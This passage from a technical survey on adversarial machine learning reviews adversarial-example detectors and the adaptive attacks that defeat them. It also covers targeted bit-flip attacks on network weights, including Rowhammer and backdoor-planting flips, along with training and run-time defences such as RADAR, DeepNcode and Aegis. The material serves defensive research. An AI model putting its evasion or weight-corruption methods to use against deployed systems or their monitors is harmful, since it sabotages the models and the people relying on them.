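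Xu and colleagues ran the same attack on their final MNIST detector, which had a much lower threshold. The attack succeeded on 68% of images when any wrong class counted as a success and on 24% when the attacker needed the least likely class. These rates fell to 1% and 0% when they limited the change in each pixel to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. They applied this limit by clipping the changes from an attack designed to minimise ℓ2 length, so an attack that searched within the limit could do better.

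They also randomly varied the filter's cutoff between black and white to make it unpredictable. When the attack could change the image by any amount, this reduced its success rate from 68% to 17%, but an attack designed for three possible cutoffs at once succeeded 46.5% of the time. Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, then got past the combined detector on MNIST and CIFAR-10 by using stronger settings for existing attacks, with little visible distortion.

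### Ten detectors tested in 2017

Carlini and Wagner carried out the broadest early test, covering ten detectors from seven papers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They considered attackers with three levels of knowledge:

- A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that a detector exists.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.
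- A perfect-knowledge attacker also has all the detector's parameters.

Six of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested were much less effective than their designers had believed, even against a zero-knowledge attacker, who does not know that a detector is in use. The designers had overestimated them mainly because the original tests used weak attacks. One detector, a second classifier that takes the network's activations as input, caught 99% of images from simple attacks. Against a stronger attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81%, with a false-alarm rate of 28%. Kernel density estimation worked on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10, where 80% of adversarial images had a higher estimated density than the originals.

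Another detector relied on a peculiarity of MNIST. The pixels around the edge of a digit image are almost always exactly zero, and typical attacks leave faint values there. The detector used this difference as a general sign of tampering, but Carlini and Wagner did not find it on CIFAR-10.

All ten detectors failed against the perfect-knowledge attacker. Carlini and Wagner measured how much more the attacker had to change an image to fool both the classifier and the detector than to fool the classifier alone. Some of their results are below, given as the average ℓ2 length of the change.

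| Detector | Test set | Change needed without detector | Change needed with detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second classifier reading the image | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Second classifier reading activations | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Kernel density estimation | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Disagreement under random dropout | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |

Second classifiers were the least effective type of detector, which is unsurprising because a detector network can have adversarial examples of its own. Attackers with limited knowledge often succeeded too. Those who trained their own copy of one detector network on separate data fooled the real one 98% of the time.

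The dropout detector was the hardest to defeat. It runs the network many times with random parts switched off and rejects images on which the runs disagree. It still caught 60% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack. They then used a new loss to find images that many random versions of the network misclassified in the same way, and 98% of these attacks succeeded. A defender who had tried only the first attack could have reported that the detector was fairly robust. On CIFAR-10, the detector forced the attacker to make changes about five times as large, but they were still invisible.

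Combining detectors helped only slightly. He et al. rejected a CIFAR-10 image if either of the two kinds of second classifier in the table, or kernel density estimation, flagged it. The change an attack needed rose from 0.11 to 0.18. The detectors missed many of the same images, and those designed to fool either second classifier also fooled the density test at least 92% of the time.

### From a detector to a classifier

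Detection seems easier than classification because a detector only has to flag an adversarial input, without finding its correct label. Tramèr proved that, if computing time is ignored, this advantage is at most a factor of two in distance. Given a detector that is robust at distance ε, one can build a classifier that is robust at ε/2 on at least as many images, with no loss of clean accuracy.

The classifier handles an incoming image x̂ as follows:

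1. Run the detector on x̂. If it accepts the image, return its label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and return the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, return a random label.

Let x be the original image and y its correct label. Suppose the detector is robust on x at distance ε, and the attacker moves x by at most ε/2 to produce x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, the label it assigns must be y, because x̂ is within ε of x.

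If the detector rejects x̂, the search in step 2 cannot come up empty, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different accepted image first, x′. By the triangle inequality, the direct distance from x to x′ is no longer than the route through x̂:

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

So x′ is also within ε of x. The detector accepts x′, and within this distance it accepts only images it labels correctly, so the label is again y.

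The search makes the classifier impractical. For CIFAR-10 and a detector robust at 8/255, the search covers changes of up to four brightness levels in either direction to each of the image's 3,072 values. That allows nine settings per value, or about 10²⁹³¹ images. When the detector is a deep network, no known efficient method is guaranteed to find an image it accepts.

### From a classifier to a detector

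Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 yields a detector that is robust at ε. The detector runs the classifier on x̂ and searches for an image within ε/2 of x̂ that gets a different label. It rejects x̂ if it finds one and otherwise returns the classifier's label.

Suppose an attacker changes an image x by at most ε to produce x̂, which the classifier mislabels. Under the usual pixel distances, the image halfway between x and x̂ is within ε/2 of both. The classifier is robust within ε/2 of x, so it labels the halfway image correctly. The search can therefore find an image within ε/2 of x̂ that has a different label, and the detector rejects x̂. The detector accepts the unaltered x because every image within ε/2 of x has the same label.

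This direction can reduce clean accuracy. The detector may reject any unaltered image on which the classifier is not robust, so its guaranteed clean accuracy is only the classifier's robust accuracy.

### The parallel with error-correcting codes

The factor of two also appears in coding theory. A simple code stores each bit three times, so the only valid codewords are 000 and 111. If one or two bits of 000 flip, the result is invalid, so the error can be detected. Correcting the error means choosing the nearest codeword. This works for one flip, since 001 is closer to 000 than to 111, but not for two, since 011 is closer to 111.

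A code that can detect up to n errors can correct half as many, rounded down, and error-correcting memory relies on this relation. In Tramèr's construction, the original image corresponds to the codeword and the attacker's change corresponds to the errors. Step 2 is a form of decoding, but it accepts any valid image within range, not only the nearest.

### What published detectors implied

The theorem can be used to check whether a claim about a detector is plausible. Tramèr took 14 published detectors and compared the robust accuracy each implied at ε/2 with that of the best classifiers then available. Where a paper reported only error rates, he calculated robust accuracy by subtracting the rates of false alarms, missed attacks and ordinary classification errors from 100%. For one CIFAR-10 detector, those rates were at most 20%, 19% and 5%, so its robust accuracy was at least 56% at an ℓ2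 distance of 4. By the theorem, this implies a classifier with at least 56% robust accuracy at distance 2, where the best known classifier had 10%.

The results reported for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier more robust than the state of the art, usually by a wide margin. Feature squeezing, for example, implied 67% robust accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 54% for the best classifier. The margins ranged from 2 to 74 percentage points, with the largest for an MNIST detector tested at a distance greater than the average gap between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. The robustness reported for that detector was impossible, because an attacker allowed to make changes that large could replace one digit with another.

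None of the papers presented its result as a breakthrough in classification. Tramèr's main explanation is that most tested only fixed attacks, and that the others probably used adaptive attacks that were too weak. Defences of language models have the same problem. In October 2025, researchers tested twelve of them with adaptive attacks and defeated most over 90% of the time, although the original tests of most had found attack success rates near zero.

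### What the theorem leaves open

A high implied accuracy does not prove that a detector fails. The implied classifier uses enormous computation to label each image, and that computation might really make classifiers much more robust. Tramèr doubts this. Adversarially trained networks can already reach 100% robust accuracy on their CIFAR-10 training images and do worse only on new ones, which suggests that they are limited more by data than by computing power. The construction uses no more training data than the detector. The later gains from generated training images fit this view, though generating them takes computation.

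The theorem also allows a practical detector to cover twice the distance of a practical classifier. Certified defences come close to this ratio. One classifier had a certified accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ distance of 4/255, and a separately developed detector had 37% at 8/255.

The theorem does not apply to some attacks that use stickers or patches. Their size is usually measured by the number of adjoining pixels they cover, and this measure does not obey the triangle inequality, as the theorem requires. The proof also concerns a detector that judges one image at a time, so it does not limit systems that look for patterns across many queries.

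### A second network trained against adaptive attacks

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, revived the idea of a second classifier but trained it on attacks designed to fool it. This verifier starts as a copy of the original classifier. It learns to recover the correct label from images altered to make the classifier choose a wrong class and the verifier miss the right one. In use, the system rejects an image if the verifier gives too little probability to the class the classifier chose.

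On CIFAR-10, 57% of successful adversarial examples at 8/255 got past the verifier, which had a false-alarm rate of 5.6%. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also tested four older kinds of detector against attacks designed for each, and 97% to 100% of the images got through across three test sets. The verifier's advantage comes from adversarial training, without which 99.8% of attacks passed. The method's other new element, which makes the training attacks imitate the activations of the target class, improved the verifier's clean accuracy but let slightly more attacks through.

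Tramèr's arithmetic gives this system a robust accuracy of about 30%, which does not imply a breakthrough. The system correctly labels and accepts at least 87% of unaltered images. The adversarially trained network from 2018 had almost the same clean accuracy and a robust accuracy of 44% without rejecting any images, although it was larger. The 30% figure may be too high, because every attack had to produce a wrong class chosen in advance.

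About 96% of attacks on CIFAR-10 passed when the limit was an ℓ2 length of 3.0. Vashagh and Razavi-Far treat this as a failure to generalise to another type of change, but the attacker could also make larger changes than in training, where the ℓ∞ limit allows an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74. On STL-10, whose images are normally 96 by 96 pixels, the same ℓ∞ limit allows an ℓ2 length of up to 5.2, and only 38% of the ℓ2 attacks passed.

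### Statistical tests in 2026

*GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied density and distance tests to models that relate images to text. These models concentrate their activations in a few directions more than an ordinary classifier does. Under assumptions based on this pattern, Hasanebrahimi and colleagues prove that adversarial images lie further, on average, from randomly chosen clean ones. They report reliable detection even under adaptive attacks. Outside tests would be valuable because one of their measures, the Mahalanobis distance, is closely related to a test that stopped none of the adaptive attacks on Vashagh and Razavi-Far's CIFAR-10 classifier.

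*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests incoming images in batches. It compares each batch with a set of clean images on how widely the activations spread and how much each image's activations vary after adding random noise to it. To set the threshold for an alarm, it repeatedly shuffles the two sets together and measures how large a difference arises by chance. This keeps the false-alarm rate at 5% or below if ordinary incoming images resemble the clean set, but a harmless change in the kind of images people send can also raise an alarm.

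With ten adversarial CIFAR-10 images at a perturbation size of 4/255, the combined test always detected an ordinary PGD attack. When the attack also tried to reduce the measured difference, detection fell to 82% with ten images but rose to 99.8% with 20. Detection using the spread measure alone fell from 100% to 19% with ten images, so most of the remaining protection came from using both measures. Carlini and Wagner had found an earlier batch test useless on CIFAR-10 even with 10,000 images.

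An attacker can avoid a batch test by sending fewer altered images. In batches of 50, Zhou and colleagues detected the ordinary attack 90% of the time when 20 images were adversarial, but only 35% of the time when 10 were. An attacker who needs only one image to get through can hide it among many ordinary ones. Even when the test correctly flags a batch, it does not identify which images to reject.

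## Training networks to tolerate flipped weight bits

All the defences described so far assume that the attacker does not change the weights. In 2019, Rakin and colleagues showed how much this assumption matters by flipping bits in the 8-bit weights of four ImageNet classifiers. They chose each flip to do as much damage as possible and counted the flips needed to push accuracy below 0.2%. Random guessing among 1,000 classes gives 0.1%. The counts below are medians of five trials.

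| Network | Weight bits | Accuracy before | Targeted flips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 488.8 million | 56.13% | 17 |
| ResNet-18 | 93.5 million | 69.50% | 13 |
| ResNet-34 | 174.4 million | 73.13% | 11 |
| ResNet-50 | 204.5 million | 75.84% | 11 |

On CIFAR-10, most networks failed within about 20 targeted flips, and storing the weights in four or six bits instead of eight made no clear difference. The attacker had the weights but no training data. Larger ResNets were no safer than smaller ones. Random flips did far less harm, and 100 of them lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points.

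Rakin and colleagues adapted adversarial training to bit flips by adding to each batch's loss the loss of the same network with one harmful bit flipped. This did not make the network more robust. They argue that among 93 million bits, some will always remain vulnerable, however many the training covers. Later methods try to reduce the damage from flips by restricting the values of the weights, training with many errors at once, or making the loss less sensitive to changes in the weights.

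### Weights with only two values

The largest weight in a layer sets the range of its 8-bit format, and flipping the top bit of any weight moves it by half that range. If most weights are around 0.02 but one is 0.5, the flip moves a typical weight by about 0.5, or 25 times its own size. In a binary layer, every weight is either +a or −a, so a flip moves it by 2a, or 0.04 if a = 0.02. Each weight has only one bit, so no bit matters more than another.

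In *Defending and Harnessing the Bit-Flip Based Adversarial Weight Attack*, He, Rakin and colleagues (2020) trained networks with binary weights. They also tested a looser version, piecewise clustering, which keeps 8-bit weights but pulls them towards two values. With these defences, the targeted attack needed 19.3 times as many flips to push a ResNet-20 below 11% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 480.1 times as many for a VGG-11.

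Those factors apply to an attacker who wants errors of any kind. *T-BFA* (2020) attacked the same defences on ResNet-20 with the goal of producing a particular wrong class. The table gives the average number of targeted flips for three versions of this goal. In the last column, the attacker also tries to keep other images correctly classified.

| Weights | Clean accuracy | Every image into one class | One class into another | One class into another, sparing the rest |
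|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 8-bit | 91.9% | 5.2 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| Clustered 8-bit | 91.29% | 5.6 | 3.0 | 8.6 |
| Binary | 88.24% | 35.5 | 17 | 16 |

The new attack sends every image into one class, which cuts a ten-class network's accuracy to 10% and so does as much damage as the original attack. *T-BFA* reports that the original attack needed 28 bit flips on the undefended network. Multiplying that by 19.3 would give about 540 flips, but the new attack needed only 35.5 on the binary network and 5.6 on the clustered one.

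Binary weights therefore still help, by a factor of about four to seven, but they lower clean accuracy by 3.7 points. Clustering lowers it less but helps only against some attack goals. *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* (2021) reports better results for clustering, which raised the number of flips needed for every attack tested and did better than using a wider network, while clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 92.16% to 91.01%.

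### Training on bit errors

In *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators*, Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2020) developed a different method for random errors, so that networks could run on low-voltage memory. Common error-correcting codes can repair only one flipped bit in a 64-bit word. If each bit has a 1% chance of failing, 13.5% of words contain two or more errors, so the network itself has to tolerate them.

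Stutz and colleagues began by clipping the weights during training, for instance to the range −0.1 to 0.1. This shrinks the largest possible error, but it also shrinks the weights, so a flip is no smaller relative to them. They attribute the benefit of clipping to redundancy. Training pushes the score of the correct class well above the others, and a network with small weights can achieve this only by using many weights together. If five weights of 0.1 replace one weight of 0.5, an error in one of them affects only a fifth of the result.

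They then injected errors during training. At its core, the objective is

min over w of E[ L(f(x; w̃), y) ], where w̃ = Q⁻¹( BErr_p( Q(w) ) )

Q converts the weights to the integers stored in memory, BErr_p flips each stored bit with probability p, and Q⁻¹ converts the damaged integers back into weights. With 8-bit weights and p = 1%, about 7.7% of the weights contain at least one error. Each training step draws a new error pattern, computes the loss with the damaged weights, and applies the update to the undamaged ones. Earlier methods trained on the measured faults of one chip, and the resulting networks did not tolerate the faults of other chips, or of the same chip at another voltage.

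In an extended version of this work, Stutz and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10 with 8-bit weights, tolerating random errors allowed energy savings of about 20%, while accuracy fell by at most 0.8 points. With 4-bit weights, the savings were about 30% and accuracy fell by at most two points.

The extended version also trains on targeted flips, by replacing the random errors with the worst ones an attack can find:

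min over w of E[ max over d_H(w′, w) ≤ k of L(f(x; w′), y) ]

Training against targeted bit flips has the same form as adversarial training on inputs, but the inner problem is an attack on the weights. Solving that problem at every step requires a fast attack, so Stutz and colleagues developed one based on projected gradient descent. Up to 320 targeted flips reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to chance, but a network trained this way kept an accuracy of 73.78%. Clipping and training on random errors also gave surprisingly good protection against targeted flips.

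This result conflicts with the failed attempt by Rakin and colleagues, and with the conclusion of He and colleagues that training on targeted flips was not promising. Clipping may explain part of the difference, because the redundancy it creates doesn't depend on which bits are flipped during training, whereas Rakin and colleagues relied on a single flip per batch.

### A flatter loss around the weights

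Another approach asks how quickly the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. For a small change Δ,

L(w + Δ) ≈ L(w) + gᵀΔ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

where g is the gradient and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives. Training brings the average gradient close to zero, so the last term, which measures curvature, largely determines the increase. Pranto, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions*, therefore add a penalty on curvature:

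min over w of L(w) + α · Tr(H)

The trace, Tr(H), is the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries and measures total curvature. The full matrix is far too large to compute because it has one row and one column for every weight. But if v is a list of random +1s and −1s, vᵀHv equals the trace on average, and vᵀHv can be computed with two gradient calculations. To keep training stable, Pranto and colleagues use only the largest curvature values and apply the penalty only when curvature rises above an earlier level.

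With Pranto and colleagues' training penalty, an attacker needed 31 targeted bit flips instead of 13 to reduce ResNet-18's ImageNet accuracy to 0.1%, and 29 instead of 11 for ResNet-50. They describe the loss of clean accuracy as negligible, although ResNet-50's fell from 76.13% to 75.09%. Training took about ten times as long as normal for CIFAR-10 networks. For ResNet-50, they applied the penalty only to the last layers, which reduced this to 1.18 times.

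They also tested bits one at a time in networks with 32-bit floating-point weights, without searching for harmful combinations. In the ordinary ResNet-50, 43.35% of the tested weights contained a bit whose flip alone reduced accuracy by more than a tenth of its original value. The new training lowered this to 36.59%, which still leaves about 4.5 million such weights. The improvement is small because the curvature formula describes small changes, and flipping an exponent bit can change a weight enormously.

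The method also flattens the loss unevenly. Pranto and colleagues examined a small digit classifier layer by layer and found that the method worked best near the output and least well in the first two layers. An attacker may prefer those early layers because an error there can grow as it passes through later ones. When Rakin and colleagues made 20 targeted flips in the first layer of a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 10.06%, whereas 20 flips in the last layer left it at 84.61%. Harmful bits are spread more evenly across the layers of ResNets, so the weakness may matter less for the networks in which Pranto and colleagues counted targeted flips.

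### Reducing the number of sensitive weights

Rahaman and Bhunia (2026), in *LEAN*, start from the weights that an attacker would choose. They estimate the damage from flipping the top bit of weight i as

dᵢ = |∂L/∂wᵢ| · Δ

where Δ is the distance the flip moves the weight. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the 1% of weights with the largest dᵢ account for 19.5% of the total damage. LEAN trains for ten further epochs, or passes through the training data, with two additional penalties. One is the average dᵢ of the top 1% of weights. The other acts on weights that are unusually large for their layer and so shortens the distance Δ for every weight in it.

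After this training, the number of weights above the original threshold for the top 1% fell from 112,000 to 13,000, and clean accuracy fell from 95.1% to 94.9%. Across nine combinations of image network and dataset, this number fell by a factor of 5 to 13, and accuracy fell by at most half a percentage point. The extra training took about 1.5 times as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning.

A penalty on gradients could hide vulnerable weights from an attacker who uses gradients to find them, without making those weights less vulnerable. Rahaman and Bhunia checked for this by actually flipping bits. Used alone at high strength, the penalty on dᵢ reduced the number of weights that appeared sensitive by almost two thirds, but flipping the worst weights did as much damage as before. Defences against adversarial inputs can fail in the same way, through gradient masking. With both penalties, the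 average increase in loss from flipping one of the 100 worst weights fell from 0.031 to 0.009. Most of that improvement came from limiting the large weights.

They also retrained the ResNet-18 with four earlier defences and attacked every version with targeted bit flips. The table gives accuracy in per cent. In the last three columns, an error-correcting code protects the 1% of weights where flips are estimated to do the most damage.

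| Training | 10 flips | 25 flips | 50 flips | 200 flips with code | 300 with code | 500 with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41 | 11 | 10 | 26 | 17 | 10 |
| Piecewise clustering | 44 | 11 | 10 | 33 | 22 | 14 |
| Hessian-aware | 44 | 11 | 10 | 31 | 22 | 14 |
| Forget-and-Rewire | 16 | 10 | 10 | 95 | 45 | 12 |
| WCAT | 80 | 48 | 18 | 95 | 94 | 75 |
| LEAN | 81 | 36 | 10 | 95 | 95 | 94 |

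Without the code, every version's accuracy had fallen to or near the chance level of 10% by 100 flips. Clustering and Hessian-aware training hardly improved on ordinary training, which casts doubt on the two- to threefold gains that Pranto and colleagues reported. However, Rahaman and Bhunia gave each earlier defence ten epochs of fine-tuning instead of its original training recipe, which may have put those defences at a disadvantage. They did not test Stutz and colleagues' bit-error training.

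With the error-correcting code, LEAN did best, because the attacker gains much less from flipping bits outside the most sensitive 1% of weights, which the code protects. It held 94% accuracy after 300 flips in all three training runs, but one run fell to chance after 500. These results assume that the code corrects every flip in a protected bit. The test did not simulate the code, and a real attacker might put more errors into one block than it can repair.

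LEAN also reduces how much of the network needs protection. The ordinary network needed the code on about 20% of its weights to lose no accuracy under 25 targeted flips, while a LEAN network needed it on 5.3%. Rahaman and Bhunia then randomly flipped 6% of the bits in the unprotected weights of these two networks. Accuracy fell to 88.0% in the ordinary network and 94.1% in the LEAN network, although the LEAN network had more unprotected weights. They ran this test only once, and the outcome can depend on which layers the errors hit.

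LEAN barely helped an ImageNet ResNet-50 resist attacks that make a network misread one class as another. With the code in place, 30 targeted flips succeeded 97.3% of the time without LEAN and 96.0% with it. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, LEAN cut the success rate from 92.7% to 3.9%. LEAN ranks weights by their effect on all classes together, so a weight that matters to only one class in a thousand ranks low. In a smaller trial on three language models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, ten targeted flips destroyed each model when the code was absent, whether or not LEAN had been applied.

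### Networks made of lookup tables

In *From Arithmetic to Logic*, Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026) study networks without numerical weights. Each unit takes K binary inputs and looks up its output, 0 or 1, in a table with one entry for each input pattern. Training sets the entries. With six inputs, the table has 2⁶ = 64 entries. A flipped entry affects the output for only one of the 64 patterns, whereas a flipped bit in an ordinary weight affects the unit's sum whenever the corresponding input is not zero.

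Bacellar and colleagues also calculate the expected error from independent random flips in ordinary networks. They rank binary weights as the most resilient, followed by plain integers, integers with a shared scale, and floating-point numbers. The advantage of fewer bits arises partly because the error is measured in integer steps. For B-bit integers, the main term of the expected squared error grows with (4^B − 1)/3, which is 21,845 for eight bits and 85 for four. If both formats cover the same range of weights, each step in the 4-bit format is 16 times as large, and the difference almost disappears. This is consistent with the similar flip counts that Rakin and colleagues found for 4-, 6- and 8-bit networks, although those flips were targeted.

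The shared scale multiplies every weight in a layer, so one error in it can damage the whole layer. In a layer with a million 8-bit weights and 40 bits for the scale and offset, a random flip hits those 40 bits about five times in a million. An attacker can choose which bits to flip, so the scale matters much more in an attack than it does to the average damage from random flips.

On small benchmark tasks, the lookup-table networks stayed accurate at random error rates that ruined floating-point networks. Nobody has yet shown that lookup-table networks can replace large image networks or language models. The 1-in-64 figure assumes that all input patterns are equally common. Real inputs may use some entries far more often than others, and an attacker could target those entries.

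### What the number of flips measures

Researchers measure the difficulty of an attack by the number of targeted flips it needs, but a published count shows only that a particular search succeeded with that many. These searches are usually greedy (they pick one harmful flip at a time), and a better combination may need fewer. The count is therefore an upper limit on the number required, just as measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on true robustness. None of these training methods has a proven minimum number of flips, and *T-BFA* showed how far a count can fall when the attacker changes the goal.

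Raising the number of flips an attack needs can still help if the hardware limits how many an attacker can make. Pranto and colleagues estimate that Rowhammer can typically flip fewer than 10 to 20 bits in well-protected memory modules. If so, raising the requirement from 13 flips to 31 could stop the attack. But that limit depends on the memory, and an attacker with more time may add flips until someone reloads the weights or a run-time check detects the damage. In *T-BFA*'s tests on a real computer with older memory, two Rowhammer flips reduced an undefended CIFAR-10 ResNet-20 to 19.88% accuracy.

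The flip count also doesn't reflect where the flips must land. Only some memory cells are vulnerable, so 13 flips at exact positions may be harder to produce than 30 anywhere in a large region. Keeping the weights secret is not a dependable protection either. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) brought the median accuracy of ten quantised models to within 2.2 points of chance on a real machine without knowing any weight values.

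## Checking and randomising a model while it runs

Training can limit the damage from flipped bits, but it doesn't detect changes to the weights. A running system can look for changes by comparing the weights with a short record made before deployment. Other defences make the computation, or the position of the weights in memory, unpredictable, so that carefully chosen flips don't have the intended effect.

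### How RADAR detects a flipped weight

In *RADAR*, Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021) designed their check around the 2019 bit-flip attack's tendency to flip the top bit of a weight. They ran the attack 100 times with ten flips each. On ResNet-20, all 1,000 flips hit the top bit of an 8-bit weight, and on ResNet-18, 913 did. A top-bit flip changes the stored integer by exactly 128, so the check mainly has to detect changes of that size.

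RADAR divides each layer into groups of weights, for example 512 per group. It adds up the integers in a group to get a sum M and keeps two bits of information about M as the group's signature:

a = ⌊M/256⌋ mod 2, b = ⌊M/128⌋ mod 2

The brackets mean rounding down, and mod 2 gives 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd ones. If M is 300, then a = 1 and b = 0. If an attacker flips the top bit of a weight of 5, the weight becomes −123 and M falls to 172. Then a = 0 and b = 1, so the signature no longer matches.

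Any odd number of top-bit flips in a group changes b. Two flips in the same direction move M by 256, which changes a but not b. Two flips in opposite directions cancel out and leave the signature unchanged. To make such pairs hard to arrange, RADAR uses a secret key to decide which weights to add and which to subtract. It also builds each group from weights far apart in the layer, and their spacing can be secret too.

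The processor recomputes the signatures whenever it loads weights from main memory for inference, and compares them with the originals stored in on-chip memory. Occasional checks would leave time for an attack between them.

### Why setting a group to zero restores accuracy

When a signature fails, RADAR sets every weight in the group to zero and keeps the model running. This works because the attack mostly turns small weights into large ones. On ResNet-20, 84% of the flips hit weights between −32 and 32, on a scale of −128 to 127. Zeroing such a weight leaves it at most 32 steps from its original value, while the flip moved it by 128. The other weights in the group are also zeroed, but most were already close to zero, and ten groups of 512 hold only about 0.04% of ResNet-18's weights.

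Ten bit flips reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet from 69.79% to 0.18%. The table gives its accuracy after RADAR zeroed the groups it flagged. The storage figures are calculated from two bits per group.

| Weights per group | Accuracy after recovery | Storage for signatures |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 66.33% | about 22 KB |
| 256 | 64.96% | about 11 KB |
| 512 | 60.69% | 5.6 KB |

The paper's abstract gives a recovered accuracy above 69%, which these results do not support. On average, RADAR detected about 9.6 of the ten flips. Its check added 1.83% to ResNet-18's running time on a simulated processor. A standard cyclic redundancy check on the same groups needed 36.4 KB and added about 10%.

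Small networks recover less well. ResNet-20 has only about 270,000 weights, and ten bit flips reduced its CIFAR-10 accuracy from 90.15% to 18.01%. With groups of eight weights, RADAR restored accuracy to 81.07%, using 8.2 KB of storage and 5.27% more time. With groups of 32, it restored accuracy to only 61.32%.

Li and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the signatures but not the key or the spacing. This attacker made the usual ten flips, plus ten more to cancel their effect on the signatures. Detection fell sharply when each group consisted of neighbouring weights, but stayed near its usual level when each group's weights were spread out. An attacker can also flip the second-highest bits instead of the top ones. Doing similar damage to ResNet-20 this way took about 30 flips, and a third signature bit detects them.

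### Hashes, decoys and encoded weights

Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021), in *HASHTAG*, replaced the sums with a hash, a short number computed from all the weights in a layer. Their hash goes through the weights one by one, combines each with the running result, and looks up the next result in a shuffled table of the numbers 0 to 255. Every entry in the table is different, so changing a single weight always changes the final hash. If an attacker changes two or more weights in a layer, the changes cancel out about once in 256 times. To save time, HASHTAG checks only the layers where a change of sign in a weight would affect the loss most. Checking between one and five layers was enough to detect all 50 attacks on each of six networks, with at most 1.3 KB of storage and no false alarms, since unaltered weights always give the same hash. HASHTAG doesn't repair the weights, so the system has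 to reload a clean copy after an attack is detected. Javaheripi and Koushanfar assume that the attacker knows which layers the system checks, but they tested only the standard attack, which doesn't use this knowledge. An attacker who flipped bits only in the other layers would leave every hash unchanged, though the attack might need more flips. The paper's comparison with RADAR uses figures from the RADAR paper, which were measured on different hardware.

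*NeuroPots* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2023) checks even less of the network. It plants decoys called honey neurons, whose weights look like the most damaging ones to flip. A checksum covers these weights, and when it fails, the system restores them from a clean copy in protected memory. *DeepNcode* (Velčický, Breier and colleagues, 2024) reports that the extra memory is at most 1.3% for ResNet-20 and less for larger networks. *ObfusBFA* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2025) lists a 9.7% increase in running time for NeuroPots, an accuracy loss of about one percentage point and a 93.3% success rate in stopping attacks. Checking so few weights works only if the attacker targets the decoys, because the checksum does not detect flips elsewhere.

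DeepNcode increases the number of bits an attacker must flip to change one valid weight into another. It stores a 4-bit weight as one of sixteen 7-bit codewords, any two of which differ in at least three bits, so one or two flips never turn a valid codeword into another. Velčický and colleagues ran 7,500 attacks on unprotected networks and found that 71% of the changes to 4-bit weights, and 80% of those to 8-bit weights, involved the top bit. They therefore assigned the most distant codewords to numbers that differ only in that bit. Changing 5 (0101) to −3 (1101) normally takes one flip, but it takes seven in the code, where 5 is 0101110 and −3 is 1010001. Attacks needed 6.6 to 7.6 times as many flips on 4-bit networks and 11.3 to 12.4 times as many on 8-bit ones. DeepNcode requires no retraining and leaves accuracy unchanged, but it increases the memory for weights by 50% to 125%, far more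 than the few kilobytes that signatures take. In return, it guarantees a minimum distance between codewords that also holds against future attacks.

### Leaving the network at a random exit

*Aegis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is designed to defend against targeted bit-flip attacks, which leave general accuracy almost intact. It attaches small classifiers to the hidden layers as early exits, where the network can give an answer without running its later layers. For each image, the system randomly picks three to five of these exits as candidates. It uses the answer from the first candidate whose confidence passes a threshold, typically 95%, or from the last candidate if none does. Bits flipped in layers after that exit do not affect the answer.

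The new classifiers also train on the outputs of a deliberately damaged copy of the network, so that they learn to cope with errors from earlier layers. The original weights stay unchanged, which matters because retraining with binary weights can make targeted attacks easier, even though it makes general attacks harder. On a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, the TBT attack succeeded 71.1% of the time without a defence and 90.4% with binary weights.

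In the table, TBT and ProFlip plant a backdoor, so any image with a certain pattern gets the attacker's chosen label. TA-LBF makes the network mislabel one chosen image. Each attack could flip up to 50 bits, and the ranges cover eight combinations of network and dataset.

| Attack | Success without defence | Success against Aegis | Success when adapted to Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBT | 64.1–100% | 10.1–36.0% | 27.0–58.1% |
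| TA-LBF | 51.8–100% | 0.3–20.1% | 10.2–60.8% |
| ProFlip | 77.4–99.1% | 15.6–33.9% | 25.8–43.6% |

The adapted attacks try to fool all the exits at once. They roughly double the success rates in many cases, but Aegis still does better than a network with the same exits and no random choice. When fixed rules chose the exit, more than 75% of CIFAR-100 images left a VGG-16 at three exits, so an attacker could concentrate on those. The adapted TBT succeeded 85.9% of the time against this network, compared with 65.9% against the undefended network and 44.8% against Aegis.

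Wang and colleagues also restricted ProFlip to the first three hidden layers, which affect nearly every exit. They judged this version ineffective, although it beat the other adapted version in six of the eight cases. Its highest success rate was 51.7%. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 6 to 28 percentage points, which would make the attack easier to notice. With 500 flips, the original ProFlip succeeded 58.3% of the time on the CIFAR-100 VGG-16. On a real PC, TBT with ten Rowhammer flips succeeded 77.8% of the time without a defence and 2.0% of the time with Aegis, but that attack did not account for the extra exits.

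All these rates are averages over random exits. An attacker who can resubmit an image gets another random draw, as with random purification of inputs.

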